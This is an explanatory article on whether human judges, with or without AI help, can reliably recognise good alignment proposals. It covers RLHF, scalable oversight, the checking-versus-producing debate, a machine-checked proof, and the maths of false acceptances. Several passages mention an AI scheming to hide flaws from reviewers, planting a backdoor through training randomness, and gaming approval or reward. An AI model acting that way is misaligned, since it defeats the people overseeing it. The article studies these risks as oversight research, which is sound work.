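# Can people recognise a good alignment proposal? Human evaluation and the scalable oversight bottleneck

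## What judging an alignment proposal involves

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers or users intend. An alignment proposal is a method, argument or research result that someone offers as a reason to think a system will act that way. Before anyone relies on a proposal, a judge has to decide whether it is good. The judge may be one reviewer, a research team or a safety committee, with or without AI tools. Many plans for aligning advanced AI assume that judges can recognise good alignment work even when they could not have produced it.

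AI companies already rely on that assumption. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. On Anthropic's scale, a model leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result.

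If a proposal is a training method, such as a recipe for fine-tuning a language model to admit uncertainty instead of guessing, the judge can run it and count the guesses before and after. A theoretical argument gives the judge less evidence. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues argued that a person listening to two AI systems debate opposite sides of a question could reach sound answers on matters too hard to settle alone. Readers had to judge this claim by thinking it through. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), counts that early work as conceptual research, meaning research that nobody can test by experiment or formal proof at the time they have to judge it.

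A proposal can also be the claim that a particular model is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute call this an overall safety assessment in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. It combines many results to estimate how likely the next AI system is to be free of scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. The judge has to check each piece of evidence and also weigh the evidence as a whole.

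Judging an alignment proposal is hard because the judge cares about behaviour nobody can safely observe. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers cannot put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Researchers therefore measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and someone must decide how much the results reveal about an advanced AI's behaviour in dangerous situations.

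### How RLHF turns ratings into behaviour

The best-known way to use human judgement in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described what became the standard method and used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT.

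About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. (A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so the data pile up quickly.) On these rankings the researchers trained a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The gap between two answers' numbers fixes the probability that a labeller will prefer one to the other:

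P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores predict that labellers choose A half the time, and a two-point lead for A predicts that they choose it about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the labellers' choices.

In the last stage, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. A penalty grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because optimising too hard for the scores produces answers that score well without being better. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

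The process checks answers only against what labellers liked, never against the truth. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that it aligns the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Those labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted other labellers' choices about 70% of the time.

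Individual raters' mistakes tend to cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, so a reward model can be steadier than any single rater. Mistakes that most raters share remain. The reward model learns to give high scores to the answers that raters wrongly prefer, and the final stage then trains the language model to produce such answers. The model may happen to generalise to something better than its raters' judgement, but nothing in RLHF ensures it. For this reason, Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026) calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

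RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes a newer method used alongside it, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a correct answer is easy to confirm. He also reports that many new projects use ratings from an AI model instead of human preference data. Neither change helps much with judging alignment proposals, because few claims about alignment have answers that are easy to confirm, and anyone who uses an AI's ratings has to decide whether to trust them.

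### The alignment MVP

In March 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, used his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, to propose a more modest goal than a complete solution to alignment. He called it an alignment MVP, after the software start-up term "minimal viable product", which means the smallest thing that does the job. An alignment MVP is an AI aligned and able enough to do alignment research, which people could then use to help align its more capable successors. Carlsmith later specified that the system must safely perform all the cognitive work of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts.

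Such a system is attractive because it can be limited in several ways. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, pointed out that it could work without an internet connection, lasting memory or long-term goals of its own, and could be worse than people at most things outside its field. It would not have to be perfectly aligned either, since its users would mistrust its work anyway and discard whatever they could not rigorously check.

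If AI systems write most of the alignment research, people no longer need to come up with the ideas, but they do need to know which ones to keep. Leike proposed automating the generation of alignment research so that researchers could concentrate on evaluating it, which he thinks is a lot easier. He also asked for closer scrutiny of this research than of other AI output. The research would shape how developers build the next generation of systems, and a misaligned AI could use it to gain power.

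In 2023, OpenAI formed its Superalignment team around this idea. The team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. It planned to build a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher first, then use it on the rest of the problem. Leike discussed the plan in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

Bowkis and colleagues describe how a programme of this kind might run over several generations. Agents of one generation work with human researchers to study how to align the next and to produce an overall assessment of its safety. If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy the new agents, which then help to assess their successors. Early on, people choose the research directions and put the assessments together. Later they act more like a funding body reading the results of its grants. Carlsmith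 distinguishes this from a full "hand-off", at which people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. An alignment MVP might still depend on human supervision, and in principle so might a system well beyond human level.

Training such a system on ratings would also differ from training a chatbot. Leike put the human feedback behind InstructGPT at around 50,000 comparisons, which is practical when the items are short answers, but judging a research paper carefully takes far more work than comparing two of them. Carlsmith also notes that alignment is a young field with few worked examples and few experts able to give feedback.

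### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work they could not judge reliably alone. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". A judge might ask an AI model to list the flaws in a proposal, split a hard question into several easier ones, or listen to two models argue opposite sides. Researchers expect these methods to build on RLHF by improving the ratings used in training. The idea dates back to at least 2016 but has mostly been used in research. Bodkin and colleagues, writing in October 2026, found no documented case of a frontier AI company using such a protocol in production.

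### Why some judgements are harder than others

Whether people can recognise a good alignment proposal depends a good deal on who is judging and under what conditions. Ouyang's contractors had passed a screening test, which was a reasonable way to choose judges of chatbot answers, but there is no agreed test for judges of alignment research. Carlsmith observes that researchers disagree about which existing alignment work is good, so it is unclear who would decide who counts as a "top human expert". Skill varies even among people hired for the same job. When Bowman and colleagues had five participants answer difficult exam questions without help, one got 84% right and the other four averaged 57%.

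Time varies at least as much. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, split among four reviewers. Automated research puts more pressure on reviewers, because AI agents can produce papers much faster than people can read them. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI work will overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They regard approval without comprehension as meaningless, so they propose an oral examination, similar to a thesis defence, in which independent auditors question the researchers responsible for a piece of work without letting them use AI. If none of those researchers can explain the work, it stops until one of them can.

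Using AI help changes the judge's task, and judges do not always have a choice about using it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher known online as roon, who wrote that staff now have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's model to read what another copy has produced. How useful this help is depends on whether the judge can tell when the helper is wrong. Participants in Bowman's experiments worked with a capable but unreliable assistant and could not easily be certain of any answer it gave.

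How the proposal was produced also matters. When a colleague writes a paper in good faith, the mistakes fall more or less anywhere, and a careful reader has a fair chance of finding them. If developers have trained an AI on reviewers' approval, Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining mistakes to be the ones that reviewers tend to miss, even if the AI has no intent to deceive. A scheming AI could also hide a flaw on purpose. Leike gives the example of training code that plants a backdoor in a model solely by controlling the random numbers used in training, which a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would approve.

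### Two ways to be wrong, and two places to look

A judge can approve a bad proposal, which is a false acceptance, or reject a good one, which is a false rejection. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A committee that rejected every proposal would never accept a bad one, but it would also never align any AI system. Both errors are common in science. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, despite a lack of supporting evidence. Physicists abandoned it after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

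Physicists could be wrong for decades without serious harm, but accepting a bad alignment proposal may lead developers to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone notices the error. In a programme that runs over several generations of AI, that system would then help to assess the next one. Rejecting a good proposal is usually less serious, because it only loses time or leaves developers using a worse method.

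A judge can examine the work itself, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, or the person, AI or procedure that produced it, which he calls process-focused evaluation. His example is a string theory textbook by a group of professors. A physicist can check the derivations, but most other readers who trust the book will do so because of who wrote it and how such books are produced.

People usually judge a proposal on both the work itself and what they know about whoever produced it, and they rely on that knowledge more than they realise. A researcher reading a colleague's paper generally has good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get the right answer. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI, so the judge has to rely more on the work itself, which becomes harder to evaluate as it grows more advanced.

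### The 2022 discussion

The question took its present form in 2022, when Leike's March essay prompted a long discussion on an online forum for AI safety researchers. The participants included Leike; Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF and was then running the Alignment Research Center; John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher; and Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography. They disagreed about whether people who could not have written an alignment proposal can tell a sound one from one that merely looks sound, and about how much AI help changes the answer.

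## Is checking easier than producing?

Leike's plan depends on the general principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he argues that in many unrelated fields people can judge work with far less effort than it takes to produce, and that this probably holds for alignment research too. If it does, a person with AI help has an advantage over a similarly capable AI that is producing the research, and can keep giving useful training signals as the tasks get harder. The advantage only has to last long enough for people to supervise a lot of alignment research.

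Leike infers from examples in other fields that checking is easier than producing in alignment too. He does not present this as proof, writing that the evidence is "gesturing very heavily towards" the conclusion, and he lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is really yours. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given string of binary data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Whether the principle extends to alignment therefore depends largely on why it holds in the examples that support it and whether the same reasons apply.

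### Games, products, jobs and papers

Leike says that judging is easier than playing in any sport or game worth watching. Spectators have to be able to see who is ahead, while playing has to be hard enough to separate the best players from the rest. A football crowd can read the scoreboard, and people watching StarCraft can compare the two players' armies and economies. This is weak evidence about research, because people designed these games so that anyone could tell who won, and games that nobody could follow would have lost their audience, whereas nobody chose the open questions in alignment for being easy to judge. Leike grants that even in games, it can be difficult to judge a chess position well.

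His next example is consumer products. Comparing smartphones is much easier than building a better one, even for vague qualities such as how pleasant a phone is to hold. Nutritional supplements are his counterexample. Checking what a pill contains requires expensive laboratory equipment, so most buyers can only take it and see how they feel. As a result, the market fills with products that do not do what their makers promise.

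Wentworth thinks most products are closer to the supplements than to the smartphones. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) lists ordinary things in his house, including a keyboard, a water bottle, a carpet and a desk. He predicts that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers do not avoid flaws they do not notice, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. In the discussion that followed, he gave the example of a screen at an awkward angle. People adjust their necks without thinking, and by the time the neck hurts, the cause is no longer obvious. He expects alignment work that people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way.

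Wentworth presents this as his own impression and admits that testing it would take a lot of work, because it would mean researching many products in depth. One commenter had the opposite experience, finding mostly good design decisions when reading up on popular products. Another pointed to technologies whose problems appeared only after years of investment or use, such as zeppelins, supersonic passenger aircraft and hydrogenated vegetable oil. These cases are closer to alignment than a smartphone is, because an AI system's most important flaws may also appear only after people have come to depend on it.

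Leike argues that employers must be able to assess their staff with much less effort than the work itself takes. Otherwise promotions and dismissals would be more or less random, and companies that skipped assessment would outcompete the rest. The argument shows that employers get some useful signal, which he does not claim is perfect, but much of it comes from results, such as sales or software that keeps running. Leike recognises that evaluation without real-world feedback is an open question. A reviewer who suspects that a program contains a trojan cannot run it to see what happens, and Leike thinks that rewriting the code could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. More generally, people can keep to what they understand when they write something themselves, but not when they review someone else's work.

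Academic papers are the example closest to alignment research. NeurIPS once sent some submissions to two separate committees, and Leike reports that the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper and 94% of the time on whether it deserved an oral presentation or a "spotlight". He considers this impressive because the reviewers spent roughly a hundredth as much time on the papers as the authors did.

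These figures look less impressive when compared with the agreement expected by chance. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter would agree on 62.5% of papers, because both would accept about 6% and both would reject about 56%. The real committees' 77% agreement is therefore a little under 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Only a few per cent of papers receive the higher distinction. If 3% do, two committees choosing at random would agree 94% of the time, so the second figure is almost uninformative. Leike also calls 77% much higher than the 70–80% agreement among labellers rating OpenAI's models. But labellers choosing between two answers would agree half the time by guessing, so their agreement is at least as far above chance as the reviewers'.

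Agreement does not show that the reviewers were right, either. Leike limits his claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge. The reviewers' decision defines success at that task. Reviewers can also approve an alignment proposal, but the people who rely on it need it to work.

### Easier, easy and reliable

Several people objected that Wentworth had argued that checking is not easy, when his opponents had claimed only that it is easier than producing. A buyer who overlooks a refrigerator's flaws is still much better off than someone who tries to build one.

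The objection is fair, and it helps to keep three claims apart:

- **Checking is easier than producing.** This compares two costs. A referee who spends a month on a proof that took ten years to find has done the easier job.
- **Checking is easy.** This concerns whether judges can do it with the time, skill and equipment they have. A month's work by one of the few people in the world who understand a proof is not easy.
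- **Checking is reliable.** This concerns whether the verdict is usually correct. Reading the label on a supplement is easy, but it says little about what is in the pill.

Checking a study can be easier than producing it and still take more time than a reviewer has. Suppose a study takes 1,000 hours to carry out and 100 hours to check properly. A reviewer with only 12 hours can't do that, and their verdict may be poor.

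Whether it is enough for checking to be easier than producing depends on what people want to do. Someone who buys a phone instead of making one gains as long as checking is easier than producing, even if the phone has some flaws. Someone deciding whether to deploy an AI system that could do irreversible harm needs the check to be reliable for every property that could cause the harm. Wentworth used this point to answer his critics. He argued that he does not need to show that most properties are hard to check, because a single hard-to-check property that people's survival depends on is enough to stop them from handing the work to AI. He agrees that people can outsource making things with easily checked properties, but those properties usually leave out some of what people care about.

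Leike's argument relies on these claims at different points. His method of training AI on human evaluations relies on checking being easier than producing. When he says that users should discard whatever they cannot rigorously evaluate, he assumes they can reliably tell which work they have evaluated properly. His everyday examples mostly support the claim that checking is easier, and give little evidence about how often a confident judge is wrong.

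### What the class NP shows

Leike's most rigorous example comes from computer science. NP is a class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. More precisely, a yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if there is a quick checking procedure V such that, for every input x:

the answer for x is yes ⇔ there is a short certificate w for which V(x, w) accepts

Here "quick" and "short" mean that the time and the length grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x, such as its square or cube.

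The standard example is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Take the formula (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c). Setting a and c to true and b to false works, and anyone can confirm this by reading the formula once. Finding a working choice can be much harder. With 100 variables there are 2^100 possible choices, about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer that tried a billion each second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Much faster methods exist, but nobody knows one that is quick on every formula.

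P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly from scratch. Nobody has proved whether P and NP are the same, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed the question as unsolved in late November 2026. Most computer scientists believe that they differ. If so, Leike's principle is strictly true for a large class of problems, because a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly.

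A comment on Wentworth's post pointed out that NP, by definition, contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. The lesson is then only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". This much narrower claim does not help determine whether judging alignment proposals is one of those problems.

The same comment illustrated the gap with the problem of choosing the refrigerator that is best for you according to your own long-term values. To turn this into an NP problem, you would have to write a procedure that accepts a refrigerator only if it is the best one, and nobody knows how to do that. Even a perfect simulation of you would not be enough, since neither what you say you want nor what you choose is quite what you value in the long run. An AI could give you a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is best, and you still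 could not check it, because the proof would start from assumptions about your values, which you do not understand well enough to tell correct assumptions from subtly wrong ones.

Another commenter replied that complexity theory does not apply to choosing a refrigerator, because that is not a computational problem. If you could write a formula that quickly gave each refrigerator a correct score, you could score every model in the shop and pick the highest, so both checking and choosing would be trivial. The shopper's difficulty is the lack of a criterion, which more computing power would not supply.

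However, having a criterion does not guarantee a quick check. The same commenter mentioned the problem of counting how many choices of values make a formula true. The question is clear, and trying every choice will eventually answer it, but computer scientists generally believe there is no quick way to check a proposed count.

One working choice of values proves that a formula can be true, but to show that it can never be true you have to rule out every choice, and most computer scientists believe there is no short certificate for this in general. The claim that an AI system will never behave dangerously is like the claim that a formula can never be true, because it covers every situation the system could meet. A single example of bad behaviour refutes it and may be easy to confirm.

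Leike uses this asymmetry in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says people are poor at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if an AI model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily decide whether it is real. This help can make a judge better at rejecting bad work, but a judge who has been shown no flaws still has to decide whether there are any.

### True Names

Wentworth has a general account of when checking is easy. In an earlier essay, *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), he introduced the "True Name" of a concept, a mathematical formulation exact enough for people to optimise hard for it and still get what they meant. Mutual information, from information theory, is an example. If two quantities have zero mutual information, nobody can learn anything about one from the other, however clever the method. An engineer who reduces the mutual information between a secret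 and a public signal to zero has therefore stopped the leak. A rougher test, such as asking a few experts whether they can read the secret from the signal, would pass many designs that a better expert could break.

In a 2022 discussion, Wentworth argued that evaluation is easy in mathematics, physics and computer science because those fields have robust mathematical formulations. Even in physics, he said, evaluation becomes hard when the thing under study has no such formulation. He thinks alignment lacks them for its central concepts, and that theoretical research on agency, which studies what goals and optimisation are, is meant to find them.

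Christiano disagreed. He placed alignment somewhere between mathematics and fields that depend on complicated judgements, and thought some kinds of alignment research were much easier to evaluate than others. He also pointed out that robust formulations are themselves easier to recognise than to find. He argued that even if recognising good work takes effort, it doesn't follow that it takes as much effort as producing it.

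Christiano seems to be right that checking an idea takes less effort than producing it. Claude Shannon had to invent the mathematics of information, and a student can now learn in an afternoon why it works. But the student also benefits from decades of other people using Shannon's definition of information and finding that it held up. If an AI proposed a new definition of honesty today, the people judging it would have no such record. They might well find the definition easier to assess than to invent and still misjudge it.

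It is also uncertain whether every important concept has a True Name. The Standard Model of particle physics covers the physics behind protein folding, but deriving protein shapes from it was too complicated, and predicting them took AlphaFold, a machine learning system. Biologists study crabs although nobody has an exact definition of one. If alignment concepts have no True Names, people will have to judge proposals without robust formulations.

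### The cipher

Wei Dai cited cryptography as evidence that people trust informal arguments too readily. Christiano answered that recognising a good cipher is plainly easier than designing one, and that recognising an attack on a cipher is easier than thinking of it. Dai then asked him to consider AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher now used worldwide that experts widely regard as secure.

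Cryptographers spent years learning what a good cipher has to withstand before AES was designed. One of the attacks they discovered was differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker studies how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form and uses the pattern to work out the key. Dai guessed that designing AES took perhaps 10% as much effort as learning to recognise a good design.

Dai added that nobody knows that AES is secure. Cryptographers have no list of every possible attack and no proof that the cipher resists them all. He suggested that if they ever learned to recognise a secure cipher with certainty, finding one would be trivial compared with the work that came before.

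Christiano's earlier point can be used to reply to Dai. Much of the effort that Dai counts as learning to evaluate went into thinking of attacks, which is production, and each attack was easier to recognise than to find. Christiano also thought that many of the failures in cryptography involved fairly obvious gaps in the formal definitions or obvious possible improvements. If AI labour had been cheap, people would have had reason to look for something better much sooner.

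The two men largely agree about the history but disagree about whether searching for attacks counts as producing or checking. For someone deciding whether to use a cipher, the label matters less than the total work required, because a judge who has never heard of differential cryptanalysis cannot tell a strong cipher from one that this attack would break. Cryptographers did this work over decades and could then apply what they had learned to each new design, while judges of alignment proposals have barely begun it. AI systems might greatly reduce the work of searching for flaws, but the example of AES suggests that even a long and serious search can only justify confidence in a design, not prove it secure.

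Dai accepted some of Christiano's points but thought that cryptography was easier than alignment. He considered philosophy the better comparison. Cryptographers can at least agree when somebody has broken a cipher, while philosophers often cannot agree on whether an objection succeeds.

### A proof that nobody understands

The clearest case of easy and reliable checking is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis released on 20 November 2026 by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who found it with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set of "trivial" ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), Alpöge published a four-page note and no paper. The proof was about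 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

He had written it in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why it is reasonable to trust one program to check another's work. Claude is statistical and can make things up, while the kernel applies its rules literally. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

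Volunteers immediately began checking the proof. They compiled the files, looked for placeholders that mark unfinished steps, and confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports using university servers to run an independently written kernel, which checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 21 November the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct.

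Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took little time, though the problem had been open for more than 160 years. Compiling the original files took about 21 hours on a powerful machine, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. After that, some of the checkers needed only minutes, with one taking about 28 and another just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. A few days later a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, which an ordinary 12-core computer can build and check in an hour or two.

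Hardly any of this required understanding the proof. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, accepted that the proof was correct but told Associated Press in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026): "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet." Maier wrote two days after the release that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. Alpöge said that a written version ran to 60,000 pages, after first joking that it was more than 250,000, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. By 22 November, Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove.

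Mathematicians usually check a proof by understanding it, and this can also be quick. In October, number theorists were discussing an OpenAI model's eight-page proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. Such zeros would be a kind of exception to a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis, and the question had been open for decades. Ben Green of Oxford cut the proof to five pages, which an expert could read and check in a few hours, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026). That expert would have to understand the proof to check it, but Lean makes it possible to check a proof without understanding it.

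Lean cannot check whether a theorem means what people think it means. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Lean confirms the claim at the top of a file but cannot confirm that the claim is the famous problem. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe writing a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, well before anyone had a proof. After the release, volunteers read the definitions by hand, and software confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem matched them. Human judgement was still necessary, but only for a short statement that mathematicians already understood very well.

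Leike anticipated part of this in 2022, when he suggested that a theorem-proving AI would be a fairly safe way to speed up alignment research based on formal mathematics, because a proof checker could evaluate everything it produced. That is more plausible now than when he wrote it. But most alignment proposals are not theorems, and someone would first have to write a formal statement that is true only if an AI system is, say, honest. In the 2022 discussion, Dai doubted that this would help much, because people would still rely on informal arguments that the formal concepts match what they care about. The refrigerator proof has the same problem. If the definition of honesty were slightly wrong, a system could still lie even if an AI gave a valid proof that the system met the definition and every proof checker accepted it.

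## How reliable the judge must be for existing methods to work

A proof checker cannot verify most alignment proposals, so a person has to decide whether to accept them. In the 2022 discussion, Leike explained how much depends on that person's reliability. His March essay had suggested that if people can recognise a good alignment proposal, perhaps with trusted AI help, then RLHF and a few related ideas might be enough to build an alignment MVP. Commenters objected that an AI could learn to write proposals that only look good. Leike replied by separating two claims that his essay had treated as one.

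The unassisted claim is that people alone can judge alignment proposals well enough to accept almost no bad ones. If it is true, Leike wrote, RLHF with a reward model should be enough for the MVP, at least "conceptually". If the raters approve only sound proposals, the model has to write sound proposals to win their approval. In practice, the reward model must also copy the raters' verdicts accurately, even on unfamiliar kinds of proposal, and the AI must behave well after training as well as during it.

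The assisted claim is that people with AI help judge proposals better than people with AI help produce them. If this is the only claim that holds, plain RLHF is not enough, because raters working alone will reward some bad proposals, and developers need scalable oversight to improve the ratings. Leike was fairly optimistic that it would work even for alignment research beyond human level.

If both claims are false, approval is weak evidence that a proposal is sound. Developers would need another reason to trust the AI that wrote it, or have to do the work without AI. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment is not yet good enough for AI systems to take over the research, and lists dishonesty and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) among the unsolved problems.

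The assisted claim only compares two abilities, so establishing it would not show that judges are reliable. A developer would still need to know how often the judges approve bad proposals.

Leike thought the unassisted claim was probably false, and agreed that people would eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI-written proposals from convincing bad ones. He was less sure it would be false for the first systems able to do useful alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he still expects people to be able to read and understand a human-level automated researcher's work, because alignment is their own field. He also reports that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks where success is a matter of judgement, although much of its scalable oversight research focused on them.

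Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that human judgement is systematically wrong on some important alignment research tasks, so approval does not indicate correctness even when the AI is not scheming. They expect that choosing and training judges more carefully, or having them deliberate in a structured way, would not be enough. In their view, that leaves either scalable oversight or training the AI on easier tasks and relying on its good performance to carry over to harder ones.

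### Why false acceptances matter more

The unassisted claim can hold even if the judge rejects good proposals. Leike wrote that precision matters much more than recall, "since you can compensate bad recall with compute". Precision is the share of accepted proposals that are good, and recall is the share of good proposals that the judge accepts. If a judge rejects nine good proposals out of ten, developers can ask the AI for ten times as many. Asking for more does not make up for false acceptances, because a larger batch also contains more bad proposals for the judge to accept.

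Let p be the share of proposals that are good, r the chance that the judge accepts a good one, and f the chance that the judge accepts a bad one. Then:

share of accepted proposals that are good = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1% of proposals are good and the judge accepts 10% of the good ones. Out of a million proposals, 10,000 are good and the judge accepts 1,000 of them. If the judge also accepts 1% of the 990,000 bad ones, that adds 9,900 bad proposals, and only about 9% of the accepted proposals are good. If the judge instead accepts 0.01% of the bad ones, that adds only 99, and about 91% are good, but the judge has to read about 910 proposals for each one accepted.

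The lenient judge would not do much better by recognising more of the good proposals. Even accepting every one of them would leave the accepted pile only half good. The same formula, written as odds, shows why:

good accepted : bad accepted = p/(1 − p) × r/f

With p at 1%, r must be about 900 times f for nine in ten accepted proposals to be good, and nearly 10,000 times f for 99 in 100. Since r cannot exceed 100%, ratios this large require a very small f. Simply rejecting more proposals doesn't help, because a judge who becomes ten times less likely to accept any proposal, good or bad, has the same ratio as before and must read ten times as many proposals to accept the same number.

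Better proposals make the judge's job easier. This table shows the share of accepted proposals that are good when r is 10%:

| Share of all proposals that are good (p) | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which studies how to divide computing power between producing answers and checking them, derives a similar limit. Suppose an AI keeps making independent attempts at a problem until a checker accepts one. More attempts make it likelier that the checker accepts something, but the chance of ending up with a correct answer never exceeds the checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Given 1,000 proposals, the lenient judge almost certainly accepts one, and it is good about 9% of the time. The strict judge accepts a good proposal about 61% of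 the time and accepts nothing about a third of the time. With 5,000 proposals, the strict judge's chance of accepting a good one rises to about 91%, while the lenient judge's stays at 9%.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for systems that combine several imperfect AI checkers. When there are many candidate answers, it is acceptable for a checker to miss some correct ones as long as the answers it accepts are very likely to be correct.

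Compute can make up for poor recall only if computers also do the reading. Leike allows 12 hours for reviewing a conference paper. At that rate, one person would need more than five years of full-time work to read the 910 proposals required for a single acceptance. A reward model could do most of the reading instead, but then the relevant f is the reward model's, which may be higher than that of the people it imitates.

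Lowering f also takes effort. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of the limits of discovery with AI, uses a simplified model in which f falls as a power of the computing spent on each check. If that power is 1, cutting f from 1% to 0.01% takes a hundred times as much computing per check. Nobody knows the right power for alignment research. In the model, more checking is worthwhile when bad candidates are plentiful and new good ones are rare, as they would be in alignment if p were near 1%.

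It is less clear that false acceptances are the worse error when the judge's verdicts are used for training, as in RLHF, rather than for choosing which proposals to adopt. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studied training with checkers that make mistakes, and its results did not establish that false acceptances do more harm in themselves. On programming tasks, a smaller AI checker had slightly higher recall than a larger one (it recognised more of the correct answers) but lower precision (a larger share of the answers it accepted were wrong). The experiment showed that high recall does not guarantee useful training rewards, but with only one training run per checker, it could not show that low precision was to blame.

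### What the formula leaves out

The value of f depends on where the proposals come from as well as on the judge, and it rises if developers have trained the AI on the judge's approval. The formula leaves this out because it treats f as a fixed property of the judge.

Even without such training, searching through many attempts can lead a judge to accept more wrong answers. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) examined mathematical problems on which an AI needed many attempts before a checker accepted an answer. The less often an AI solves a problem, the larger the share of accepted answers that are the checker's mistakes. Human experts re-marked a sample of accepted answers and found that the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts the problem had needed. AI judges given the same job underestimated the checker's errors. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) found that when a system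 generates several answers to a hard prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of a false acceptance grows with the number of answers.

A low acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge is strict. The strict judge in the example accepts about one proposal in 910, and 91% of the accepted proposals are good. A judge with the same r of 10% but an f of 0.1% also accepts about one in 910 when only one in a thousand of the AI's proposals is good, but then only 9% of the accepted proposals are good.

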